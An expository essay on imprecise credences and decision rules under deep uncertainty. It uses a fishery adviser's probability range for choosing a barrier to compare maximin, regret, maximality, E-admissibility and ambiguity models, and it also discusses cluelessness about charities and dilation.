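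The most promising solution is to accept, as Lyon does, that the ends of the range are blurred, and to weight each probability by how well it fits the evidence. Carr suggests that these weights are just the believer's credences about which credences the evidence supports. If so, the theory is a version of the traditional one, in which a person has a precise credence in collapse and is also unsure whether it is the rational one to have. Carr thinks this second kind of uncertainty does everything imprecise credences were meant to do and avoids their problems with decision-making. Elga argues, for example, that imprecise credences can lead people to turn down bets that together guarantee a profit.

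DiGiovanni agrees that the ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. The barrier example supports this, since moving an end of the range slightly often changes no comparison between plans, whereas changing a point credence from 0.35 to 0.36 changes the recommended barrier.

Carr's alternative also doesn't tell the adviser what to report. Carr doesn't say which precise credence is rational when the evidence is unclear, because Carr thinks people should suspend judgement about that. Two advisers could therefore study the same surveys, follow Carr's advice, and report 0.3 and 0.4. The first would recommend the full barrier and the second the smaller one. If each added that it was unsure whether the evidence supported its figure, the authority would be in much the same position as if it had received a range.

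### Averaging the range into one number

Defenders of single numbers often suggest weighting each member of the credal set by its plausibility, which gives a second-order distribution, and using the average of that distribution as the credence. They point out that most people find some members more plausible than others, and that a bare range omits this information.

DiGiovanni replies that people often have no better basis for the weights than they had for the original probabilities. If the adviser can't say how to balance old catch records against new climate models, it probably can't say whether the records deserve 40 or 60 percent of the weight. It might still give an answer if forced, and it can treat that answer as evidence without making its credence precise. How much the answer should count depends on whether such hunches tend to be right in that field. People's hunches about the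 stock market, for example, can be systematically overconfident.

If the adviser has no reason to favour any of several possibilities, it could follow the principle of indifference and give each the same probability. This works well for the faces of a die, but for a continuous quantity the answer depends on how one describes the quantity. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 unit long. If belief is spread evenly over the possible side lengths, the chance that a cube's side is at most half a unit is 1/2. If belief is spread evenly over the possible face areas, the chance of the same event is 1/4.

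The same problem affects the fishery. Suppose its chance of collapsing is the same every year. Then the adviser can express the same range as a chance of collapse over 50 years, a chance of collapse in any one year, or an average time until collapse. But spreading belief evenly over each of these gives a different average for the 50-year chance.

| Quantity over which belief is spread evenly | Its range | Average chance of collapse within 50 years | Better barrier |
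|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of collapse within 50 years | 10 to 60 percent | 0.35 | Full |
| Chance of collapse in any one year | 0.21 to 1.82 percent | 0.38 | Smaller |
| Average time until collapse | 55 to 475 years | 0.22 | Full |

The recommended barrier changes from one row to the next, even though nothing about the fish does. Scientists face such choices in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two quantities in climate models, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. One is the inverse of the other, so spreading probability evenly over the first spreads it unevenly over the second.

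To average over the descriptions as well, the adviser would need a complete list of them, and there are infinitely many, since any power of a cube's side length describes the cube equally well. Some philosophers would instead apply the principle to whichever quantity is most basic in explaining the others. That might favour the yearly chance over the 50-year chance, because the first determines the second. But the yearly chance depends on breeding, fishing and water temperature, so the adviser would have to decide where the explanation stops. When a well-supported theory identifies the basic quantities, an average over them deserves some trust. Otherwise, an adviser that reports an average should name the quantity it averaged over and check whether another reasonable choice would change the plan.

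### The record of precise forecasts

Precise forecasts may also contain useful information even when forecasters can't justify them. The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave numerical probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyses 888,328 of these forecasts, which 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions.

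The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They then made the forecasts coarser by dividing the probability scale into categories and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three categories, any forecast above 67 percent becomes 83.3 percent. Two categories correspond roughly to phrases such as "we judge that", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to the verbal scales that US intelligence agencies use.

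The table gives the average percentage by which rounding worsened the scores. "Superforecasters" are people who finished in the top 2 percent in any year.

| Group | Average score before rounding | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

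The percentages for superforecasters are huge partly because their errors were so small to begin with. Someone who gives 98 percent to an event that happens scores 0.0004, and rounding to 83.3 percent raises the score to about 0.028, 69 times as much. The median losses are smaller but still substantial, at 10.2, 54.7 and 141.7 percent for seven, three and two categories. Superforecasters lost accuracy in every part of the probability scale, and Friedman and colleagues found broadly similar results over shorter and longer periods within the tournament, so the results don't depend only on easy questions or near-certain forecasts.

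These results are a strong argument against using wide ranges out of habit. An adviser that says "67 to 100 percent" when it could have said 95 percent withholds useful information. The results also weaken the claim that numbers without an explicit justification must be arbitrary, since many of these forecasts rested on judgement and their fairly fine distinctions were still informative.

However, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 categories, each about 9 percentage points wide. The researchers' cautious statistical tests probably understate this ability, but the result doesn't support treating 0.35 and 0.36 differently. The study also didn't test credal sets. A rounded forecast is still a single number, whereas a forecaster who reports a range isn't claiming that its midpoint is the right figure.

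The larger gap in the evidence is about long-term forecasts. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show how precision affects accuracy over several years. On longer periods, DiGiovanni quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the rounding study's authors, who found in earlier research that the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. Tetlock also wrote that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything beyond the obvious ten years ahead.

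The fishery forecast covers 50 years. Fish stocks may be easier to predict than politics, since biology limits how fast they can grow, but the tournament results can't show this. Gregory Lewis, whom DiGiovanni also quotes, argues that forecasters who beat chance on hard political questions should expect similar thinking to give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do good. This is reasonable if the questions are similar, but tournament questions had answers within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes and researchers could see whether precision helped. Distant effects provide no such feedback, and someone has to judge how far success in tournaments carries over to predicting them. DiGiovanni thinks this judgement should itself be highly imprecise.

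Long-range plans also depend on many uncertain steps. If a good outcome requires three independent things to go right, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of all three is anywhere from 0.064 to 0.216, so moderate imprecision about each step produces more than a threefold difference in the result. When predicting rare catastrophes, errors in the third decimal place, too small to matter in the tournament, can be larger than the plan's effect on the probability of catastrophe.

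### The case for giving a number anyway

The strongest reason to give a number is that the authority has to do something. Nate Soares, a defender of precise credences whom DiGiovanni quotes, says that every decision is a kind of bet, including the decision to wait and gather more information. If expected utility is all that matters, building the full barrier is a bet that the probability of collapse is below 0.356, and building the smaller one is a bet that it is above. If an adviser declines to give a number, the authority still has to make this bet, and it may fall to officials who have read and thought less about the question.

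Soares also argues that a person with precise credences can be as humble as anyone. They can expect to be surprised and to change their credence a great deal, look for possibilities they have overlooked, and value new information highly. On this view, Knightian uncertainty is not a separate kind of uncertainty that calls for a separate theory. The blogger Scott Alexander adds that "imperfect information still beats zero information". An authority that makes hundreds of decisions could gain a lot from guesses only slightly better than chance, and the rounding study shows that people can lose such gains by being too vague.

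DiGiovanni accepts Alexander's point, since a range of 0.1 to 0.6 is also imperfect information and rules out a lot. They disagree about what a choice reveals. A person who can't rank two plans by their consequences can choose between them for other reasons, such as a promise or a duty to correct an existing wrong. The authority might build the smaller barrier because the law protects the fishery, without any belief about whether the probability of collapse is above 0.356. If the consequences of ordinary actions were uncertain enough, even a choice between two charities might have to rest on such reasons.

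Defenders of numbers can answer that such reasons have to be weighed against the consequences. Following a legal duty could mean giving up a gain of 46 points or avoiding a loss of 44. A probability would help the authority weigh these possibilities, but only if it carried information. The authority can check this for next year's catch by comparing the adviser's past forecasts with what happened. It has no such record for a collapse within 50 years. If the authority still asks for one figure, the adviser can give the number it would choose if forced, provided it labels the number a forced guess and explains how it arrived at it.

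## Choosing a plan when the report is a set of probabilities

Suppose the authority accepts the adviser's range for *p*, 0.1 to 0.6. With a single figure, it could simply compare the three plans' expected utilities, which are 100 − 200*p*, 36 − 20*p* and 20. The answer would be fragile, though, because the two barriers tie at a *p* of about 0.356, and the better one changes between 0.35 and 0.36. With a range, each barrier has a range of expected utilities, and the authority needs a further rule to choose between them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that conflict over which barrier to choose.

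### Rules that score every plan

The best-known rule is maximin expected utility, which statisticians call Γ-maximin. It scores each plan by its lower expectation, *L*(*f*), and chooses the plan with the highest score. The full barrier scores −20, the smaller barrier 24 and no barrier 20, so the authority builds the smaller barrier. Each score is the plan's lowest average over the set of probabilities, and the plan's worst outcome can be lower. For example, the smaller barrier is worth only 16 if the fishery collapses.

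No plan on the authority's list does worse elsewhere in the range than at *p* = 0.6, so here maximin gives the same ranking as expected utility at 0.6. In general, its ranking needn't match the one given by any single probability. Suppose someone proposes fish farms, which score 100 if the wild fishery collapses and −80 if it survives. Their expected utility is −80 + 180*p*, which has its lowest value, −62, at *p* = 0.1. Maximin would then use *p* = 0.1 to evaluate the farms and *p* = 0.6 to evaluate the barriers.

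The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each plan by a weighted average of its worst and best cases, *aL*(*f*) + (1 − *a*)*U*(*f*), where *a* is between 0 and 1 and a larger *a* expresses more pessimism. The full barrier scores −20*a* + 80(1 − *a*), or 80 − 100*a*, and the smaller barrier scores 34 − 10*a*. The full barrier scores higher only if *a* is below 46/90, or about 0.51. The rule is the same as maximin when *a* = 1, and it ranks plans by their best case alone when *a* = 0.

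Dembo and colleagues fitted a weight of this kind to each subject's choices in the portfolio experiment from the first section. The best-fitting values clustered just above 0.5, close to the point where the two barriers tie. An adviser that guessed an ordinary person's pessimism could easily put it on the wrong side of that point.

Under a distribution *P*, a plan's regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best plan under *P*. Minimax regret selects the plan whose greatest regret over the credal set is smallest. The full barrier's greatest regret is 24 − (−20) = 44 points, which occurs if 0.6 is the right probability. The smaller barrier's is 80 − 34 = 46, which occurs if 0.1 is right. The greatest regret from building nothing is 60. The rule therefore selects the full barrier, which has the lowest of the three figures.

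That result is as easily reversed as the one at 0.35, because when there are two plans and the difference between them is linear in *p*, minimax regret always picks the same plan as expected utility at the midpoint of the range. Raising the upper end from 0.6 to 0.62 moves the midpoint to 0.36 and reverses the decision. Savage's original version of the rule, which ignores probabilities and compares outcomes, favours the smaller barrier. The full barrier could turn out 120 points worse than building nothing, while the smaller barrier could fall at most 64 points short of the best plan.

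Regret also depends on which plans are on the list. At *p* = 0.6 the fish farms are worth 28 points, so adding them raises the full barrier's greatest regret from 44 to 48. The smaller barrier's stays at 46, so the rule now selects the smaller barrier. The farms' own greatest regret is 142, far too high for the rule to select them. An adviser could therefore change which plan is chosen by adding one that has no chance of being chosen itself.

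### Rules that only reject plans

Other rules give the authority a shortlist. Under maximality, it rejects a plan *f* if some single alternative *g* has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, which means that *L*(*g* − *f*) is above 0. The smaller barrier's expected utility is at least 4 points higher than that of no barrier throughout the range, so the authority rejects building nothing. The difference between the full barrier and the smaller one ranges from −44 to 46 points, so the authority keeps both on the shortlist because neither is better under every distribution.

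E-admissibility keeps a plan if it is the best plan under at least one distribution in the set. The full barrier is best when *p* is below 0.356, and the smaller barrier is best from there up to 0.8. Building nothing is best only above 0.8, which is outside the range, so the shortlist is again the two barriers.

The two rules can disagree when there are three or more plans. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares them on bets about a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, and three of those bets are enough to show the difference.

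| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lowest expected payment | Highest expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| C | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Bet C is worth more than B when the probability of heads is below 0.35, and more than A when it is above about 0.41. Neither A nor B beats C across the whole range, so maximality keeps C. But at every probability at least one of them beats it, so E-admissibility rejects it. Maximin chooses C because its lowest payment, 2.35, is higher than the lowest payment of either A or B.

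Troffaes gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility. Someone who picks A with a 20 percent chance and B with an 80 percent chance expects 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than C in both cases. No lottery can beat an E-admissible plan in this way, because a plan that does at least as well as each alternative under some distribution also does at least as well as any average of them under that distribution. The argument is weaker for a body that can't choose by lottery, and a coastal authority might find it hard to defend drawing lots for a barrier.

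In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) points to a drawback of E-admissibility. The rule would allow C in a choice against A alone or B alone, but forbid it when A and B are both available. An adviser can apply maximality using a table of differences between pairs of plans, but must consider the whole list of plans at once to apply E-admissibility.

A cruder rule, interval dominance, rejects a plan only if its upper expectation is below another plan's lower expectation. It rejects building nothing, because 20 is less than 24. But it can keep a plan that maximality would reject. In the earlier example of the two sluices, the northern site is always 1 point better if the oyster beds are equally likely to die with either sluice. Interval dominance still keeps both sites, because their ranges, 18 to 28 and 17 to 27, overlap. The rule is faster to apply, since ten plans need only 20 bounds,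 compared with 90 for maximality. Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter.

Under these rejection rules, unlike under maximin, the shortlist can only shrink or stay the same as the credal set narrows. Maximin usually selects a single plan even when the adviser knows nothing, so getting a single plan from it is not evidence that the adviser knows something.

The authority must still choose between the two shortlisted plans. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Bradley gives flood defences as an example of something people must design before they know how floods will be distributed. Bradley argues that when uncertainty is severe, rationality may only be able to rule out some options.

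The economist Truman Bewley proposed an inertia rule, under which people keep the status quo until some alternative is better under every distribution. If the authority now has no barrier, it could build the smaller one but not the full one. If it had already approved the full barrier, it would keep it, so the same evidence would lead to different barriers depending on what a previous board had approved. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) suggests that inertia may describe organisations reasonably well, but notes that many people consider it less than rational.

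### Separating the evidence from the attitude

Some people can say how plausible each distribution is and still dislike not knowing which is right. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule for them. It scores a plan by

*V*(*f*) = Σ *μ*(*P*) *φ*(E*ₚ*(*f*)),

where *μ*(*P*) is the weight on distribution *P*, and *φ* is an increasing function that turns each expected utility into a score. If *φ* is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility with the average probability. If *φ* rises less and less steeply, losing 10 points under one distribution matters more than gaining 10 under another that is equally weighted. The curve then expresses aversion to ambiguity.

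A convenient curve is *φ*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*kx*)/*k*, where a larger *k* means a stronger aversion. Take *k* = 0.01 and put equal weights on collapse probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6. The full barrier's expected utilities are 80 and −20. Averaging *e*^(−0.8), which is 0.449, and *e*^(0.2), which is 1.221, gives 0.835, the same figure as a plan worth 18.0 points for certain. The smaller barrier's expected utilities are 34 and 24, and its equivalent certain value is 28.9, so it ranks well above the full barrier.

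With these equal weights, a *k* of about 0.0008 is enough to switch the choice to the smaller barrier, because the full barrier led by only 1 point to begin with. The choice depends on the weights as much as on the curve. If 0.1 gets three-quarters of the weight, the full barrier scores 44.3 to the smaller barrier's 31.4 at *k* = 0.01, and it stays ahead until *k* reaches about 0.021. As *k* increases without limit, the choice approaches maximin over the distributions with nonzero weight.

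This suggests that the adviser could supply the weights and the authority the curve, but the adviser may have no basis for the weights. Gilboa and Marinacci call the need for weights a disadvantage compared with maximin. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the smooth rule from axioms about choice, and studied a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true distribution. That case fits repeated draws from an urn much better than one fishery's next 50 years.

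The table applies the rules to the original three plans. Lower regret is better. The smooth model's figures are certainty equivalents.

| Rule | Full barrier | Smaller barrier | No barrier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at 0.35 | 30 | 29 | 20 | Full |
| Expected utility at 0.36 | 28 | 28.8 | 20 | Smaller |
| Maximin expected utility | −20 | 24 | 20 | Smaller |
| Hurwicz, *a* = 0.5 | 30 | 29 | 20 | Full |
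| Hurwicz, *a* = 0.6 | 20 | 28 | 20 | Smaller |
| Greatest regret | 44 | 46 | 60 | Full |
| Smooth model, equal weights, *k* = 0.01 | 18.0 | 28.9 | 20 | Smaller |
| Maximality | Keep | Keep | Reject | Either barrier |
| E-admissibility | Keep | Keep | Reject | Either barrier |

### The theorem behind maximin

Much of maximin's standing in economics comes from a theorem in Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in a journal in 1989. The theorem is about "acts", which assign a result to every possible state of the world, such as collapse or survival. The result may itself be a lottery with known odds. A person can mix two acts into a third by using a coin or another chance device with known odds.

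Expected utility depends on the independence axiom. If someone prefers *f* to *g*, they must also prefer a mixture of *f* with any third act *h* to the same mixture of *g* with *h*. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when *h* is constant, meaning it gives the same result in every state.

The barrier case shows a reversal of preference that the weaker axiom permits but independence forbids. Suppose there is an even chance that a court will overrule the authority's choice of barrier and impose its own scheme. If that scheme is worth 20 points whatever happens to the fishery, maximin still favours the smaller barrier, because the lowest expected utilities are 22 with the smaller barrier and 0 with the full one. If the court would instead order the fish farms, the full barrier combined with the farms has an expected utility of 10 − 10*p*, which never falls below 4 in the adviser's range.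 The smaller barrier with the farms has −22 + 80*p*, which can be as low as −14. Maximin now favours the full barrier, because the farms do well when it does badly and so act as a hedge.

Gilboa and Schmeidler add an axiom of uncertainty aversion. If a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. For example, someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from Ellsberg's urn with unknown contents, yet prefer to toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back. The toss gives an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Full independence would require indifference between the coin toss and either bet.

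The other axioms are more familiar. The person can rank every pair of acts, and the rankings are consistent. Small enough changes in a mixture don't overturn a strict preference. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The person isn't indifferent among all acts.

The theorem is that a person's preferences obey all these axioms exactly when there are a utility function *u* and a closed, convex set *C* of probability distributions such that the person prefers whichever act has the higher minimum expected utility over *C*. The preferences determine *C* uniquely, and they determine *u* except for the choice of zero and unit. If the preferences also obey full independence, *C* contains only one distribution and the person maximizes ordinary expected utility.

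Anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if consulting the set *C*, but *C* needn't describe what they know or believe. Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of a person who bets on a coin as if its chance of heads were exactly 0.5. That person may know that the coin is fair, or may know nothing about it and not mind. A small *C* can reflect good information, a relaxed attitude to bad information, or both.

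Dembo and colleagues show how hard it is to separate the weight a person gives the worst case from the set of probabilities they consider. In the experiment they analysed, one pattern of choices fits two kinds of people equally well. One considers every distribution that the known facts allow and gives the worst case a weight of 3/4. The other uses pure maximin but considers only distributions in which each uncertain state has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. The same thing happens in the barriers example, where a Hurwicz weight of 0.8 on the range from 0.1 to 0.6 gives each of the three plans the same score as maximin on the range from 0.1 to 0.5.

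So an adviser can't work out an authority's beliefs about the fishery from the authority's cautious choices. The adviser also shouldn't present a set *C* inferred from those choices as a summary of the evidence, since part of the set's width may come from the authority's caution.

### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Gilboa and Marinacci concede that worst-case reasoning can look "almost paranoid". The rule treats nature as an opponent who sees the plan and picks the most damaging distribution. That makes sense for a bank planning against burglars, but the authority managing a fishery faces no such opponent. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

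Part of the answer is that *C* can be smaller than the set of distributions the evidence allows. Someone who obeys the axioms may have left out the most alarming distributions before taking the minimum, and so may be only moderately cautious. This is a good defence of the axioms as a description of people, but it doesn't help an authority that applies maximin to the adviser's full range, because then no distributions have been left out.

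Applied this way, maximin makes the choice of barrier depend entirely on the top of the range. If the upper probability of collapse is below 0.356, the authority builds the full barrier. Between 0.356 and 0.8 it builds the smaller one, and above 0.8 it builds nothing. One new fisheries model with a figure of 0.85 would lower the smaller barrier's worst value to 19 and cancel the project, even if a hundred other models gave figures near 0.1. Modest errors do no harm here, though, because the top of the range could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.75 without changing the decision.

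One fix is to let implausible distributions count for less. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a family of rules, called variational preferences, that add a penalty *c*(*P*) to a plan's expected utility under *P* before taking the minimum. Suppose the penalty is 0 up to a collapse probability of 0.6 and then rises steadily to 10 points at 0.85. At 0.85 the smaller barrier now scores 19 + 10 = 29. Its lowest score is again 24, at 0.6, so it beats building nothing. Maximin is the special case in which every penalty is either zero or infinite.

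Someone still has to set the penalties, which raises much the same difficulty as choosing weights. A simpler safeguard is for the adviser to say which model or expert produced each end of its range, and whether the plan would change without that source. The authority can then examine any extreme source that affects the plan. Maximin also causes problems when people learn new facts between decisions, as the next section explains.

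### When nobody knows whether distant effects are good or bad

In the barrier case, the authority ignores consequences after 50 years. Mogensen considers a decision-maker who counts every consequence, however remote, and compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets and saves a young child's life for roughly $4,500, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for seriously ill children at about $7,500 each. Judged by direct effects alone, the Against Malaria Foundation looks clearly better.

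The indirect effects are much harder to judge. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. A larger population might produce more inventions or put more strain on the environment. Any of these changes could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and so affect an enormous number of future lives. Mogensen argues that under any reasonable probability distribution, these long-term effects account for nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations.

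Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, saving one life is worth as much as reducing the risk by one part in ten quadrillion. Suppose, for illustration, that a $4,500 gift for bed nets could change the risk in either direction by ten times that amount, compared with the same gift to Make-A-Wish. The long-term difference between the gifts then ranges from −10 to 10 lives. Adding the one child the nets save, and ignoring the value of the treat, shifts the range to between −9 and 11.

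Neither gift is better under every distribution, so maximality permits either. So does E-admissibility, which always gives the same result as maximality when there are only two options. Like the small improvements discussed earlier, the child's life would break a tie but can't settle a comparison this uncertain. Minimax regret would favour the bed nets, with a maximum regret of 9 against 11 for the other gift, but only because the invented range was centred on zero before the child's life was added.

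Mogensen concludes only that someone whose sole aim is to do the most good, who has a credal set this wide and follows maximality, need not prefer the bed nets to Make-A-Wish. Adding a third charity could change which options maximality permits. In a choice between the full barrier and nothing, maximality permits both, but adding the smaller barrier rules out building nothing and still permits the full barrier. Mogensen acknowledges that another charity could similarly rule out Make-A-Wish, but expects the same difficulty to recur with other leading health charities. Projects aimed directly at the far future don't easily avoid this difficulty, because the evidence that they work is also weak.

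One response is that unknown effects cancel out. According to *The Cluelessness Objection*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts this for effects that are random as far as anyone can tell. Saving a stranger today might cause a genocide in a thousand years or prevent one, and nothing suggests that either is more likely, so it seems reasonable to treat the two as equally probable and ignore them. With population growth, however, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and a principle of equal probabilities doesn't resolve it.

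A critic could instead deny that the credal set is wide enough to include both signs. Mogensen admits that this can't be proved either way, and relies on the intuition that the evidence is very ambiguous. Under one proposed principle, a person's range should cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. James Joyce's counterexample is a coin of unknown bias drawn from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards one side, another with an equal bias towards the other. Any bias is possible, yet the credence in each side should be exactly 1/2. The principle has no accepted replacement, so Mogensen and a critic could agree about all the population studies and still disagree about how wide the range should be.

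Others may doubt maximality itself. If someone's credence in an event ranged from 0 to 1, maximality would permit them to risk ten billion points on it for the chance to win one. That is hard to accept, although a lower probability of losing of even one in a billion is enough to rule the bet out. Mogensen defends the rule only modestly, arguing that every rival has faults too and none seems better overall, so people shouldn't draw conclusions that maximality would forbid.

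Bracketing lets a person choose while accepting both the wide range and the rule. They set aside the effects that leave them clueless and decide based on the rest. In the charity case, they would set aside the effects on distant generations, compare one child's life with one child's treat, and give to the bed nets. This matches how most conscientious people behave, and it doesn't require them to invent a probability for the far future.

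Bracketing requires a reason for ignoring effects that may be far larger than the ones that remain. It can also give conflicting answers. Suppose a sea wall changes the welfare of three villages by *x*, 2 − *x* and −3 − *x* points, where *x* could be anything from −10 to 10. The total is −1 − *x*, which might be positive or negative. Ignoring the third village leaves a guaranteed gain of 2 points, while ignoring the second leaves a guaranteed loss of 3. Bracketing therefore needs another principle for choosing which village to ignore. It is more convincing when the effects divide naturally, as with effects on a child alive today and effects on people in the distant future.

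### What a recommendation leaves out

Two advisers with the same evidence could recommend different barriers. An adviser that reports only "build the smaller barrier" may have used maximin, a Hurwicz weight of 0.6 or the smooth model with a mild aversion, while one that reports only "build the full barrier" may have used minimax regret or the midpoint of the range. The range from 0.1 to 0.6 rules out building nothing, but the choice between the barriers depends on an attitude to uncertainty, and an adviser that gives only a recommendation has chosen that attitude for the authority.

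An adviser that favoured one of the barriers for some other reason could abuse this by finding a respectable rule that justifies it, without misstating any probability. The authority can guard against this by choosing its rule, or at least its weight on the worst case, before it sees the range. It should also settle the list of plans in advance, because under minimax regret adding a plan can change which of two others ranks higher.

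A more useful report would give the bounds on the difference between each pair of plans, and add that the two barriers tie at a collapse probability of 0.356, or at a weight of 0.51 on the worst case. Officials could then debate whether avoiding a loss of 44 points matters more to them than a possible gain of 46. If they still want a recommendation, the adviser can recommend the smaller barrier and state that it used maximin expected utility over the range from 0.1 to 0.6. If it left out distant effects, it should list them and say whether including them would leave it undetermined which plan is better.

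## Updating on new evidence and choosing in sequence

So far the authority has made one decision based on one report. Over the years it would receive new reports as surveys came in and use them to make further decisions.

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in it, as the adviser did after the earlier survey of young fish. Any distribution that gave the new evidence a probability of 0 is removed from the set.

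Suppose a survey finds few young fish, a result three times as likely if the fishery will collapse as if it will survive. A distribution that gave collapse a probability of *p* now gives it 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*). The bottom of the adviser's range moves from 0.1 to 0.25, and the top from 0.6 to about 0.82. The bad news raises the range, as it should, but also widens it slightly.

The widening is easier to see in odds, the probability of collapse divided by the probability of survival. The survey triples the odds under every distribution, so the top of the range still has 13.5 times the odds of the bottom. That ratio gives the widest range of probabilities when the range is centred on 0.5, and a narrower one as the range approaches 0 or 1. Two more surveys like the first would move the range to between 0.75 and 0.98. A wider range therefore doesn't always mean that the adviser knows less.

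The first survey also affects the choice of plan because it raises the top of the range above 0.8, where building nothing is better than building the smaller barrier. An authority using maximin would now build nothing, and one using maximality would put that option back on its shortlist.

### Dilation

Some observations turn an exact probability into a wide range. Suppose long records show that this year's spawning is equally likely to be high or low, so the adviser reports a probability of exactly 0.5. A gauge in the estuary detects which it was, but the installer may have reversed the wires, which would make the gauge always display the wrong answer. Let *x* be the probability that the wiring is correct. Nobody has any evidence about the wiring, so the adviser's set includes a distribution for every *x* from 0 to 1. Every distribution in the set treats the wiring as independent of the spawning.

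The gauge then reads "high". Either spawning was high and the wiring is correct, which has probability 0.5*x*, or spawning was low and the wires are reversed, which has probability 0.5(1 − *x*). These add up to 0.5 whatever *x* is, so the probability that spawning was high, given the reading, is 0.5*x*/0.5 = *x*. Each distribution's probability of high spawning moves from 0.5 to its own value of *x*, and the adviser's report widens from exactly 0.5 to the range from 0 to 1. A reading of "low" would produce the same range, because each distribution would move to 1 − *x*.

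This is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether the statement is true paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the statement on one side and its negation on the other, putting the true one on heads. If the coin lands with the statement facing up, the calculation is the same as for the gauge, and your credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to cover the whole range.

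White finds this absurd, since seeing a statement you know nothing about seems to give you no evidence about how the coin landed. His more formal objection uses van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Roughly, if you know that rational learning will give you a certain credence tomorrow, you should adopt it today. Your credence in heads will spread to the whole range whichever side lands up, so the principle implies that it should cover the whole range before the toss, even though you know the coin is fair. White concludes that your credence in the statement should not have been imprecise in the first place.

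The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the charge of irrelevance well by pointing out that the observation is irrelevant only for a distribution that gives the statement a probability of exactly 1/2. Someone sure that the gauge was correctly wired would rightly treat a "high" reading as proof of high spawning. Several experts with different precise views about the wiring would all give high spawning a probability of 0.5 before the reading and disagree after it, without any of them reasoning badly.

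In reply to the Reflection argument, James Joyce argues that the two possible future states of belief are different, even though both have the range 0 to 1. Distributions that favour correct wiring give high spawning a high probability after a "high" reading and a low one after a "low" reading. Each distribution also satisfies the Reflection Principle on its own, because its expected future credence is *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/2, which is 0.5.

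Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that this difference is of the wrong kind. In White's example, you learn either that the statement is true exactly when the coin landed heads, or exactly when it landed tails. That changes how your beliefs about the coin and the statement are connected, but not obviously how confident you are in heads. Topey compares this to the case of a man who can't remember who came to his party, and whose friend will tell him one of two facts about the guests. If he would be equally confident that Amanda came whichever fact he learned, he should have that confidence now, even though the two facts would leave him with different beliefs about the other guests.

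Topey adds that if your attitude to heads did depend on which side landed up, your attitudes to the statement and to its negation must have differed before the toss. Yet you had the same evidence for each, namely none. Defenders of imprecise credences must therefore reject the Reflection Principle in this case, or explain why this credence should have been precise.

It seems reasonable to reject the principle for ranges but keep it for each distribution, because a range for one event omits the connections between events. Those connections matter to an overseer because, after a reading of "high" or "low", an inspection that found the wiring correct would prove that spawning matched the reading.

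An authority that received "exactly 50 percent" on Monday and "0 to 100 percent" on Tuesday might reasonably suspect that the adviser is faulty. The adviser should explain in the second report that spawning was high only if the gauge is correctly wired, and that it can't say how likely that is, so that the authority knows to send an electrician.

Giving up credal sets may not remove the problem. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence. An adviser with precise credences avoids dilation, but only by choosing a value for *x*. If it chooses 0.5, the reading leaves the probability of high spawning unchanged, and if it chooses 0.6, a "high" reading raises that probability to 0.6, although the adviser had no evidence for that figure.

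### Belief inertia

An adviser that knows nothing about the fishery might begin with a range from 0 to 1 for the probability of collapse. Under member-by-member updating, that range would stay the same unless the adviser observed something that ruled out either collapse or survival. Distributions that start at 0 or 1 stay there, and the others still fill the space between them. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

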